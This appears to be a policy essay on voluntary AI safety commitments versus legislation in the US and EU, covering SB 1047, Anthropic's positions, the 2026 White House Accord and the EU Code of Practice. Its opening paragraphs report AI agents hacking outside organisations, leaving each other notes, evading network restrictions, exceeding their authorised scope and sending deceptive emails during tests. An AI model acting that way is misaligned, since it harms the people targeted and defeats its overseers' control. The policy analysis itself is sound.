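In the summer of 2026, three developers disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's researchers traced the attack to early May, when agents struggling with their tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Models from Anthropic and Meta reached outside systems through badly configured test environments. Self-governance therefore failed to keep the models contained during testing, even though the companies had every reason to contain them. It is not clear that a law would have prevented this. SB 53 didn't, and the UK government's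 AI Security Institute had similar trouble when it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July. It gave the models internet access and switched off key safeguards, and they took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. A law could more plausibly have guaranteed a prompt report to a regulator and an investigation that the developer did not control.

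The best evidence for self-governance is that OpenAI and Anthropic then paused or delayed some of their work, though no law required them to. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around its network restrictions during training, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

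Those decisions were costly, especially the one to withhold a flagship model, and they count against the view that companies never put safety before revenue. But they came after highly public failures and while Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, so they don't show how developers behave without that scrutiny. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold a model that exceeded its instructions, since few customers would want one.

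A regulator with the power to act before harm occurs could have ordered the same pauses, and it, rather than OpenAI, would have decided when they ended. It could also have imposed a pause on a developer less willing to stop. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September and didn't claim that its own restraint made legislation unnecessary.

### The June 2026 order

By then President Trump had created another voluntary arrangement, signing an executive order on 2 June 2026 that invited developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed in May to let CAISI assess early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

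*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes how the arrangement works. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. After that, the developer is expected to release the model first to "trusted partners" chosen in collaboration with the government.

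A developer that declines to take part faces no penalty under the order, though Levi and colleagues warn that it may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. The designation also depends only on a model's cyber capabilities, while SB 1047 covered a wider range of dangers.

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, attributes the delay to worries about American competitiveness. Industry leaders may therefore have weakened the order, but neither account suggests that they did so by pointing to safety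 frameworks or earlier commitments.

Officials then worked out the details over two months. In early August they presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House, and the companies agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish it. Nolan's sources said that it applied to closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities that posed a national security risk, but that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". It appeared to exclude open models. During the 30-day review, the company's own employees would have limited access to the model. This might reduce the danger from unreleased models used inside a company, but only during the review.

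Critics disagreed about whether the framework was too weak or too strong. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook only the companies could read would not protect the public. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Both complaints may be right. If a developer can't realistically refuse the review, it will influence the developer's behaviour much as a law would, but outsiders can't read the standard or check that officials apply it evenly.

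The White House presented its order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, as an alternative to regulation. In it, Trump credited American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order also bars its use to create a mandatory licence for new models. At least one industry group still wanted legislation. In the National Artificial Intelligence Association's *Response to WH Executive Order*, its chief executive, Caleb Max, asked Congress for one federal standard to end the "conflicting patchwork" of state laws.

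### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Trump and six technology executives signed the newest commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The six executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

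IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the main terms. Each company will

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they don't hack into other systems
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and have problems fixed
- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator
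- put an independent committee of its board in charge of the process.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

On paper, the Accord goes further than the 2023 commitments, which required no outside auditor. Its signatories have voluntarily promised third-party evaluation, which legislators dropped from the New York and California bills. But the auditor will report to the company's own board, whereas SB 1047 would have required a developer to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report and let the attorney general see the full one.

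The Accord isn't legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally" binding and stressed that the industry would police itself, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The Accord may still gain some legal weight indirectly. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that didn't sign. A company that never hired an auditor might then struggle to convince a court that it had been careful, but the question would usually reach a court only after someone had been harmed and sued.

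On the public evidence, President Trump used the Accord to argue for light regulation, and he came close to offering it in place of legislation. Asked at the signing why the rules weren't tougher, he answered that the chief executives "love" America. The companies did not go as far. They agreed in the text that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and said they would carry out the controls and audits whether or not a law required them. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had both been asking for government guardrails. A legislator may still decide that the Accord makes a bill less urgent, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was at the lunch.

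On 3 December, officials met the six signatories (with SpaceX listed in place of xAI) to agree on dates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce how they would implement their controls by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. All of these dates were still in the future when the White House announced them, so it was too early to tell whether the companies would keep their promises.

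## The argument that law is premature

A developer can admit that its promises do less than a law would and still ask legislators to wait. This is the prematurity argument, and it needs five premises:

- good practice is still unknown
- statutes are hard to revise
- wrong rules cost more than waiting
- voluntary experiment produces knowledge that later law can use
- there is time to wait

Legislators' ignorance alone is not a reason to delay a law. If nobody learned anything from companies' experiments, legislators would know just as little in ten years. If a disaster were likely next year, a crude rule might be better than none.

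David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and called it the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Developers who call a law premature point to how little is known about a technology early on. They tend to leave out that the technology becomes harder to control later, which is a reason not to wait. Collingridge thought that people who have to decide in ignorance should prefer choices whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct easily, rather than wait for better information. This gives legislators a reason to prefer a statute that an agency can adjust, and developers a reason to keep a model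 on their own servers, where they can withdraw it, instead of publishing weights that they can never recall.

### Anthropic's proposal of July 2024

Among developers, Anthropic made the fullest version of the argument, about California's SB 1047. On 23 July 2024 it wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. It also said that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that regulation should supply them.

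Anthropic's main objection was to pre-harm enforcement. At the time, the bill required a developer's tests to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. Developers would also have had to consider guidance that a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, had yet to write. The state could have sued for large penalties even if nobody had been harmed. Anthropic thought this approach might suit a mature industry, but said AI safety was a field "where best practices are the subject of original scientific research".

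Anthropic offered its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as evidence. Its leaders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting the policy, yet the first product launch under it exposed many ambiguities. If the people who wrote the policy could not foresee how it would work, an agency that had never built a frontier model might well require the wrong things. But Anthropic also reported that, after two launches, it found the policy effective and the burden reasonable. It apparently thought it knew enough to recommend that every frontier developer have such a plan, though not to say what every plan should contain.

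Its alternative would require a company that spent more than $100 million on training a model to publish a safety and security protocol, but the state would neither prescribe nor enforce the content. Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly make sure that companies published their protocols and did not misrepresent whether they followed them. If a substandard protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

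Under what Anthropic called deterrence, each developer would choose its own precautions and pay if they failed, so the state would not need to know in advance which ones worked. But a developer can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $10 billion causes $100 billion of damage, it loses at most a tenth of that amount, so the prospect of being sued gives it too little reason to take care. Deterrence also depends on a court being able to say afterwards what a good protocol would have contained. Anthropic expected best practices to emerge from the companies' experiments, so a catastrophe in the first few years would have reached the courts before anyone had settled what those practices were.

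### What the amendments changed

On 15 August Wiener announced a long list of amendments. Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with that overview and with the text the California Legislature passed.

| Anthropic's request | In the final bill? |
|---|---|
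| Limit enforcement before harm to missing, ignored or misrepresented protocols and imminent catastrophes | Partly: fines for safety violations only after harm or for an imminent threat, but injunctions still available for the whole bill |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but its main duties went to the Government Operations Agency |
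| Drop uniform pricing for computing power and AI models | Yes |
| Drop criminal penalties and references to perjury | Yes |
| Have developers publish redacted protocols instead of filing them with the new agency | Yes, with the full text available to the attorney general |
| Ask for less precision in describing tests, especially before training | Partly: specific tests on record before release instead of before training |
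| Treat a modified model as new only above $10 million or 10 per cent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly: $10 million |
| Drop the duty on data centres to identify large customers | No |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections and exclude contractors | Mostly no |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents | No |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | No |

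Anthropic got much of what it wanted on the fines, its central point. Wiener also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law. He said he had addressed the "core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry", according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. Calvin credits conversations with academics and open-source developers as well as industry, so the changes were not all due to Anthropic.

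This is nevertheless better evidence for the critics' charge than anything OpenAI or CalChamber wrote about their commitments. Anthropic cited its experience with a voluntary framework as a reason to remove penalties from a bill, and the bill's author removed many of them. It is less certain that this forestalled a stronger law, because the stronger version might not have become law anyway. Anthropic argued that its amendments would broaden support for the bill, and Newsom vetoed even the milder version.

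### The letter to Newsom

Amodei stopped just short of endorsing the bill in a letter to Newsom on 21 August. Anthropic now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It considered the new text about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. It still worried about injunctions being issued before any harm had occurred, and about the Government Operations Agency's power to issue binding rules for auditors, which might lead auditors to focus on the wrong things.

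Amodei argued that the immaturity of the science was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early", but also a reason for a law that pushed companies to develop that science instead of spending only on more powerful models. In his view, SB 1047 would do this by having courts consider the quality of a company's safety protocol when they assessed liability.

Amodei therefore recommended regulation that could adapt quickly, such as a requirement to have a safety process whose content the law does not prescribe. He thought prescriptive rules might make more sense later, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years", once best practices were better established. But in the same letter he warned of potential for serious misuse in perhaps one to three years. If serious misuse became possible after one year and best practices took three to establish, the public would be exposed for two years without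 prescriptive rules. Amodei wanted adaptable regulation during that gap, which people leave out when they quote his timetable as a reason to have no law.

### Objections to the premises

Legislators don't need to know the best way to test a model before they require companies to test it and explain how. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a bill that set no particular standards for a developer's safety plan but required the developer to disclose whether and how it assessed and managed catastrophic risks. A procedural law like this can be in force while the science is still changing.

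As Amodei pointed out in his letter to Newsom, if transparency is the only duty, a company can openly adopt very weak precautions and face nothing worse than public disapproval. Schuett and colleagues recommend broad principles that would require more than transparency, for example that systems should be safe and secure. They assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. Principles cost more to enforce and leave companies less sure of what the law requires, though Schuett and colleagues think frontier developers can cope with that uncertainty. The premise that good practice is unknown is therefore a fair objection to detailed rules but a poor one to broader duties.

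How hard a statute is to revise depends partly on how legislators write it. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory federal testing for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under their bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Updating the definition would therefore be slow. The FRONTIER Act of 2026 instead licenses competing organisations to verify developers' work. These verifiers could improve their methods without a new statute, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work failed in practice. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this approach, presents it as a way to keep pace with the science,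 although nobody has yet shown that it works for frontier AI.

In its July letter, Anthropic feared that static rules would go out of date, but it also feared giving an agency "very wide latitude" to define the standards. An opponent with both concerns is difficult to satisfy, because an agency needs some latitude to keep rules up to date. A legislator who reduces either rigidity or discretion will usually increase the other.

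Anthropic had a serious point about the harm wrong rules can do. Companies that build their compliance departments around a poor test may keep using it for years, and bad rules could discredit the whole idea of regulating catastrophic risk. But waiting can be a mistake too. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the evidence dilemma. In a passage quoted by the Assembly committee, it says that measures based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary or useless, but that waiting for better evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible".

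A hypothetical example shows why the dilemma is hard to resolve. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and has an even chance of preventing a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. The rule is worth having if the chance of that catastrophe is above 2 per cent a year. For a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.2 per cent. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster precisely enough to know whether it exceeds such a threshold. The case for waiting is stronger if the rule might also do harm, as Anthropic feared. But a flawed rule does not necessarily cost more than waiting, and legislators can repeal it, whereas they can't reverse a catastrophe such as an epidemic.

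Voluntary experiment also has supporters outside the companies. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, argued in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act* (2025) that state laws were keeping developers from innovating and experimenting freely. He thought such experimentation was probably the best way to learn how to reduce the risks. He wanted Congress to permit the deployment of new models, create regulatory sandboxes (trials in which a company is exempt from some rules) and stop states from enforcing laws based on the remotest possibility of existential disaster. He thought good experiments tolerate errors that are "small and diverse" and allow people to learn from them.

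That argument is persuasive for most uses of AI. A company whose model gives bad tax advice can fix it, and its competitors can learn from the mistake. But the laws in dispute concern mass casualties and damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars, where the first error may do more harm than its lessons could justify. Experiments are also useful to legislators only if somebody reports the results. Amodei told Newsom that neither the public nor lawmakers could verify whether companies followed their plans or what their tests had found. When Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments in 2025, they could confirm only about half of what they looked for.

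Hawley and Blumenthal's answer was to make testing compulsory. The Energy Department would test the models, and developers would have to provide code, training data and weights on request. The department would then use the evidence to write a plan for permanent oversight. A law can therefore be a way to acquire the missing knowledge. Compulsory testing might teach legislators more than voluntary testing, because companies could not choose what to reveal, but it would also give one department some of the companies' most valuable secrets.

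Whether legislators have time to wait depends on how long they need to pass a law as well as on how quickly the danger grows. In July 2024 Anthropic could reasonably say that existing systems were mostly not yet capable of catastrophic harm. A month later Amodei wrote to Newsom that he did not expect Congress to act in time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei observed that in four years AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If Congress takes several years to pass a law and does not start until good practice is clear, the law will arrive several years after that. Anyone who wanted prescriptive rules in force by August 2026 needed to begin work at about the time of Amodei's August 2024 letter.

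### Two years later

Amodei's estimate of two to three years meant a date between August 2026 and August 2027. In June 2025, halfway to the earlier date, he asked Congress only for transparency. He opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws and proposed a federal standard under which developers would adopt testing policies and disclose them, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

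A year later, on 10 June 2026, Amodei wrote that it was "time to go beyond transparency" (quoted in Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). He said that frontier models should undergo compulsory testing and auditing, as aircraft do, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic published a regulatory framework alongside the essay, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The change came two months before the earliest date in the letter to Newsom, which is good evidence that Anthropic had not been using immaturity as a permanent excuse.

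In 2024 he had said that rules should become more prescriptive as best practices became better established, but the evidence Turan reports from the 2026 essay concerns the discovery that frontier models posed "very real risks" to cybersecurity. Practice had also developed, though a quarter of the frameworks that METR compared set no capability thresholds. Anthropic seems to have made the change because it decided that the risks had grown too serious to keep waiting for best practices to become established.

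By October Anthropic had turned its framework into a draft federal bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would have to

- test their models for serious risks
- publish safety plans and reports on new models
- protect whistleblowers
- report major incidents to the Commerce Department
- undergo regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the department.

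Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. (In 2024 Anthropic had said that 72 hours was too short for developers to report incidents, although telling the government about a finished assessment is easier than reporting an incident while responding to it.)

Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent danger that it would cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The company had already accepted enforcement against imminent catastrophic risks in July 2024. Its position had changed more on compulsory testing and outside evaluation than on blocking dangerous models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable"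 but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Others also concluded that some duties were ready for law. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, and California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). There is much less agreement on what a test should contain or how safe a model must be to pass. According to Fathom, the FRONTIER Act requires "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk" and leaves the methods to the verifiers. The first premise is therefore still partly true of detailed technical rules, though Anthropic and OpenAI no longer treat it as a reason to keep testing voluntary.

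On 30 November Amodei went further and outlined legislation with five main elements, including risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and evaluators with "employee-like access" to the companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Companies would also have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic planned to try a wait of only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). In 2024 the company had wanted experiment to come before detailed rules, but its chief executive was now proposing a legal waiting period at least four times as long as the one it was about to test.

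Even if Congress agrees with him, it has to write the law. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both chambers in November, but the form of any action on AI was still unclear on 1 December.

### When the waiting should end

A claim that a law is premature is much more useful to a legislator if it includes a condition for ending the wait. The condition in Newsom's veto was an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. The working group he convened published its final report in June 2025, so anyone could see when the analysis was done. Three months later he signed SB 53, which was narrower than the bill he had vetoed a year earlier.

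Amodei's condition in 2024 was vaguer, because he did not say who would decide when best practices were well enough established. If developers decide, they can keep the condition from being met by disagreeing. His estimate in years was more useful, because outsiders could ask in 2026 whether he had changed his mind.

Legislators can also respond to a request for more time by delaying when a requirement takes effect. In July 2025 the Assembly committee proposed that SB 53 require annual outside audits, but only from 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. A company that objects only because auditors aren't ready should find such a delay acceptable. If it still opposes the requirement, it probably objects to being audited. Legislators removed the audit requirement before the final text despite the long delay.

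As Frazier summarises them, his three principles for federal legislation (experimentation, adoption and information sharing) don't include a point at which experiment should give way to restriction. He may still be right about the value of experiment. But AI will keep changing, so somebody will always be able to say that the latest models are too new to regulate, and a legislator who accepts that argument this year has no reason to reject it next year.

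Anthropic made a new argument of this kind in October 2026, after its draft bill had reached the press. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the draft left out some of what the company would like to see in law, partly because some ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay on pacing, were "so new" that the company was still working out whether and how to put them into legislative language. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company shows legislators what it wants when it circulates a bill, and that a weak draft may become the starting point for negotiation. Cimino gave no date for finishing the work, but Amodei published his outline about six weeks later.

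## Codes of conduct in place of rules: the European Union

Governments have also argued that binding rules would be premature. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the EU AI Act, France, Germany and Italy objected to "un-tested norms" for the most versatile AI models and proposed codes of conduct instead. If the rest of the EU had agreed, the developers of these models would have regulated themselves, at least at first.

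The European Commission drafts EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then amend and pass them. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it sorted AI systems mainly by their use. A system for screening job applicants, for example, would be "high-risk" and subject to strict requirements. A model such as GPT-3, which could screen applicants but also write poems, did not fit this scheme, and how the law should treat such models was still in dispute two years later.

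### OpenAI's paper of September 2022

OpenAI gave its view in a seven-page white paper for Commission and Council officials. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, revealed it in TIME magazine, which had used freedom of information requests to obtain documents about the company's lobbying. OpenAI wanted legislators to

- stop treating general-purpose systems as high-risk by default
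- drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work, and rely on the Act's labelling duty instead
- exempt minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions
- let developers update a system quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.

The company also described its own precautions at length, including a ban on generating images of specific people. It called its approach "industry-leading" but worried that the law might treat all its general-purpose systems as high-risk. Perrigo took this to mean that the precautions should be enough to keep the systems out of that category. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summarised the message as "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that companies boast about their safety measures but resist making them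 a legal minimum.

This is close to the sufficiency argument, and OpenAI made it ten months before the White House commitments. But the company accepted the labelling duty, so it wasn't asking to go unregulated. A Commission official who knew about an earlier meeting in June 2022 told Perrigo that OpenAI's staff had said they were doing all they could to reduce the risks, but had not explicitly claimed this entitled them to lighter rules.

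Parliament adopted its version of the Act in June 2023 without the amendment OpenAI disliked or earlier wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. Instead, it gave providers of "foundation models", its term for powerful models trained on large quantities of data, a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. But Google and Microsoft had asked for much the same, arguing that the strictest duties should fall on whoever put a model to a high-risk use. That argument does not depend on the developer having any safety measures. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had written the paper at policymakers' request.

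### The three-country proposal

In the autumn of 2023, the Parliament and Spain, which was negotiating for the member states, proposed a stricter tier for "high-impact" foundation models, with red-teaming before release and outside audits afterwards, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law. France, Germany and Italy replied with a non-paper, an informal document stating a government position. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), they opposed having two tiers and recommended "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

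The mandatory part was small and would require each developer to publish a model card for every foundation model, describing the model's capabilities, its limits, and perhaps the results of red-teaming. The contents would follow best practice among developers, and a public body could help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report one another for breaking the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations.

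The governments proposed an initial observation period without sanctions, but did not say how long it should last. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and did not correct the problem, legislators "could" create a system of sanctions after an analysis and an impact assessment. This was a weak threat because carrying it out would have required a new political decision. Apparently, a developer could also have released a model after publishing a card that recorded alarming test results.

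The three governments suggested that the codes follow the principles of the G7's Hiroshima process, a set of voluntary commitments for AI developers. They were therefore offering voluntary commitments in place of rules that Parliament wanted in the statute. Their main reasons, though, were that they believed the risks lay in how people applied AI and that they wanted European companies to compete in the "global race of AI". Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide", as quoted by DailyAI.

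Verfassungsblog attributes the proposal to pressure from two developers, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France. Neither could convincingly argue that its record made a law unnecessary, because Mistral was less than a year old and hardly any developer had published a safety framework by then.

Smaller companies could have a reason to resist a tier meant mainly for their American rivals. The governments feared that customers would trust small European providers less if only the large ones had to follow the code, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. That is a reason to apply the same rules to everyone, but it doesn't explain why those rules should be weak.

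Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023) reported that officials from the Parliament walked out of the talks because of the attempt to change course. Amnesty International's head, Agnès Callamard, accused the three governments of "bowing to the tech industry's claims" that the Act would curb innovation, according to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023). Even she thought they had given in to an argument about innovation, and she did not mention developers' promises.

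### The duties in the final Act

The three governments lost on the main points. The Act has two tiers of rules and lets the Commission fine companies that break them. Every provider of what the final text calls a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models also have to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

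But legislators worded the additional duties broadly and did not specify how to comply. CSIS attributes this to the technology's newness, and adds that member states' negotiators had been reluctant from the outset to impose obligations on frontier developers. The Act also leaves outside evaluation optional, although Parliament and Spain had wanted audits. This is probably the clearest loss from the stricter proposal, and the three countries' opposition may well have contributed to it.

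They also got something like their observation period, because the duties began on 2 August 2025 but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later. Unlike in the non-paper's proposal, the penalties then became available automatically, whether or not anyone had broken the rules in the meantime.

### How the Code of Practice works

The legislators left the missing details to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A developer can use it to show that it complies with the Act, in a process that works as follows:

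1. The Act sets a duty in general terms, such as reporting serious incidents.
2. Independent experts, after consulting companies and others, turn the duty into specific measures. For incidents, the code sets a deadline of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other harms.
3. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirm that the code is adequate.
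4. A developer signs the code, follows it, and points to this as evidence that it has met the duty in the Act.
5. A developer that doesn't sign has to prove in some other way that it complies.

The code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are binding. A signatory that departs from the code doesn't automatically break the law, but it loses its easiest way of showing compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

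This writes a form of the equivalence argument into law, and OpenAI later cited the code when it asked California for similar treatment. The main safeguard is that public authorities approved the code, which a company can't rewrite as it can its own safety framework.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, along with xAI, which had signed one chapter.

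| Signed | Developers | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Whole code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Aleph Alpha and others | Legal certainty and less paperwork, the benefits the Commission offered |
| Safety and security only | xAI | Said it supported AI safety, but considered the other chapters harmful |
| None | Meta | Said the code restricts innovation |

xAI's partial signature, which Outlook Business (2025) describes, does not excuse it from the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta has to obey the whole Act without the benefit of the code. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, by contrast, signed a code with a statute and fines behind it less than two years after they had pressed for self-regulation without either.

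Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, encouraged companies to sign the code by describing it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Companies did not get everything they wanted, though a critic could quote her description as proof that the industry wrote its own rules. The code requires outside evaluation of the most advanced models unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. Companies objected that this went beyond the Act, but Bengio, who chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, insisted that they should not "grade their own homework".

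### The campaign for delay

The experts published the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late, according to *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025). Developers had about three weeks to study it before their duties began. Earlier that month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked the Commission in an open letter to suspend the Act's main obligations for two years. They complained that unclear and overlapping rules were making Europe less competitive. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on time.

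It later proposed a narrower delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. The part on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026. The table compares the main dates before and after that change, using National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| Rules | Original start | New start |
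|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change |
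| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Legislators said they agreed to the delay because technical standards and national authorities were late. This version of the prematurity argument is easy to test, because anyone can see whether a standard exists. Legislators also set fixed dates, so companies can't count on another extension if the standards are late again.

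Politicians presented the package as a way to simplify the law and protect competitiveness. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, dismissed the changes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* as "more cosmetic than real" and said the EU had only given itself more time. But the sixteen-month delay is a real loss for someone who relies on the postponed protections when applying for a job or a loan.

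Voluntary safety frameworks could hardly have justified that loss. They deal with dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and have little to do with whether a bank's software treats borrowers fairly. Legislators left unchanged the duties that the frameworks do resemble, those for the most powerful general-purpose models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

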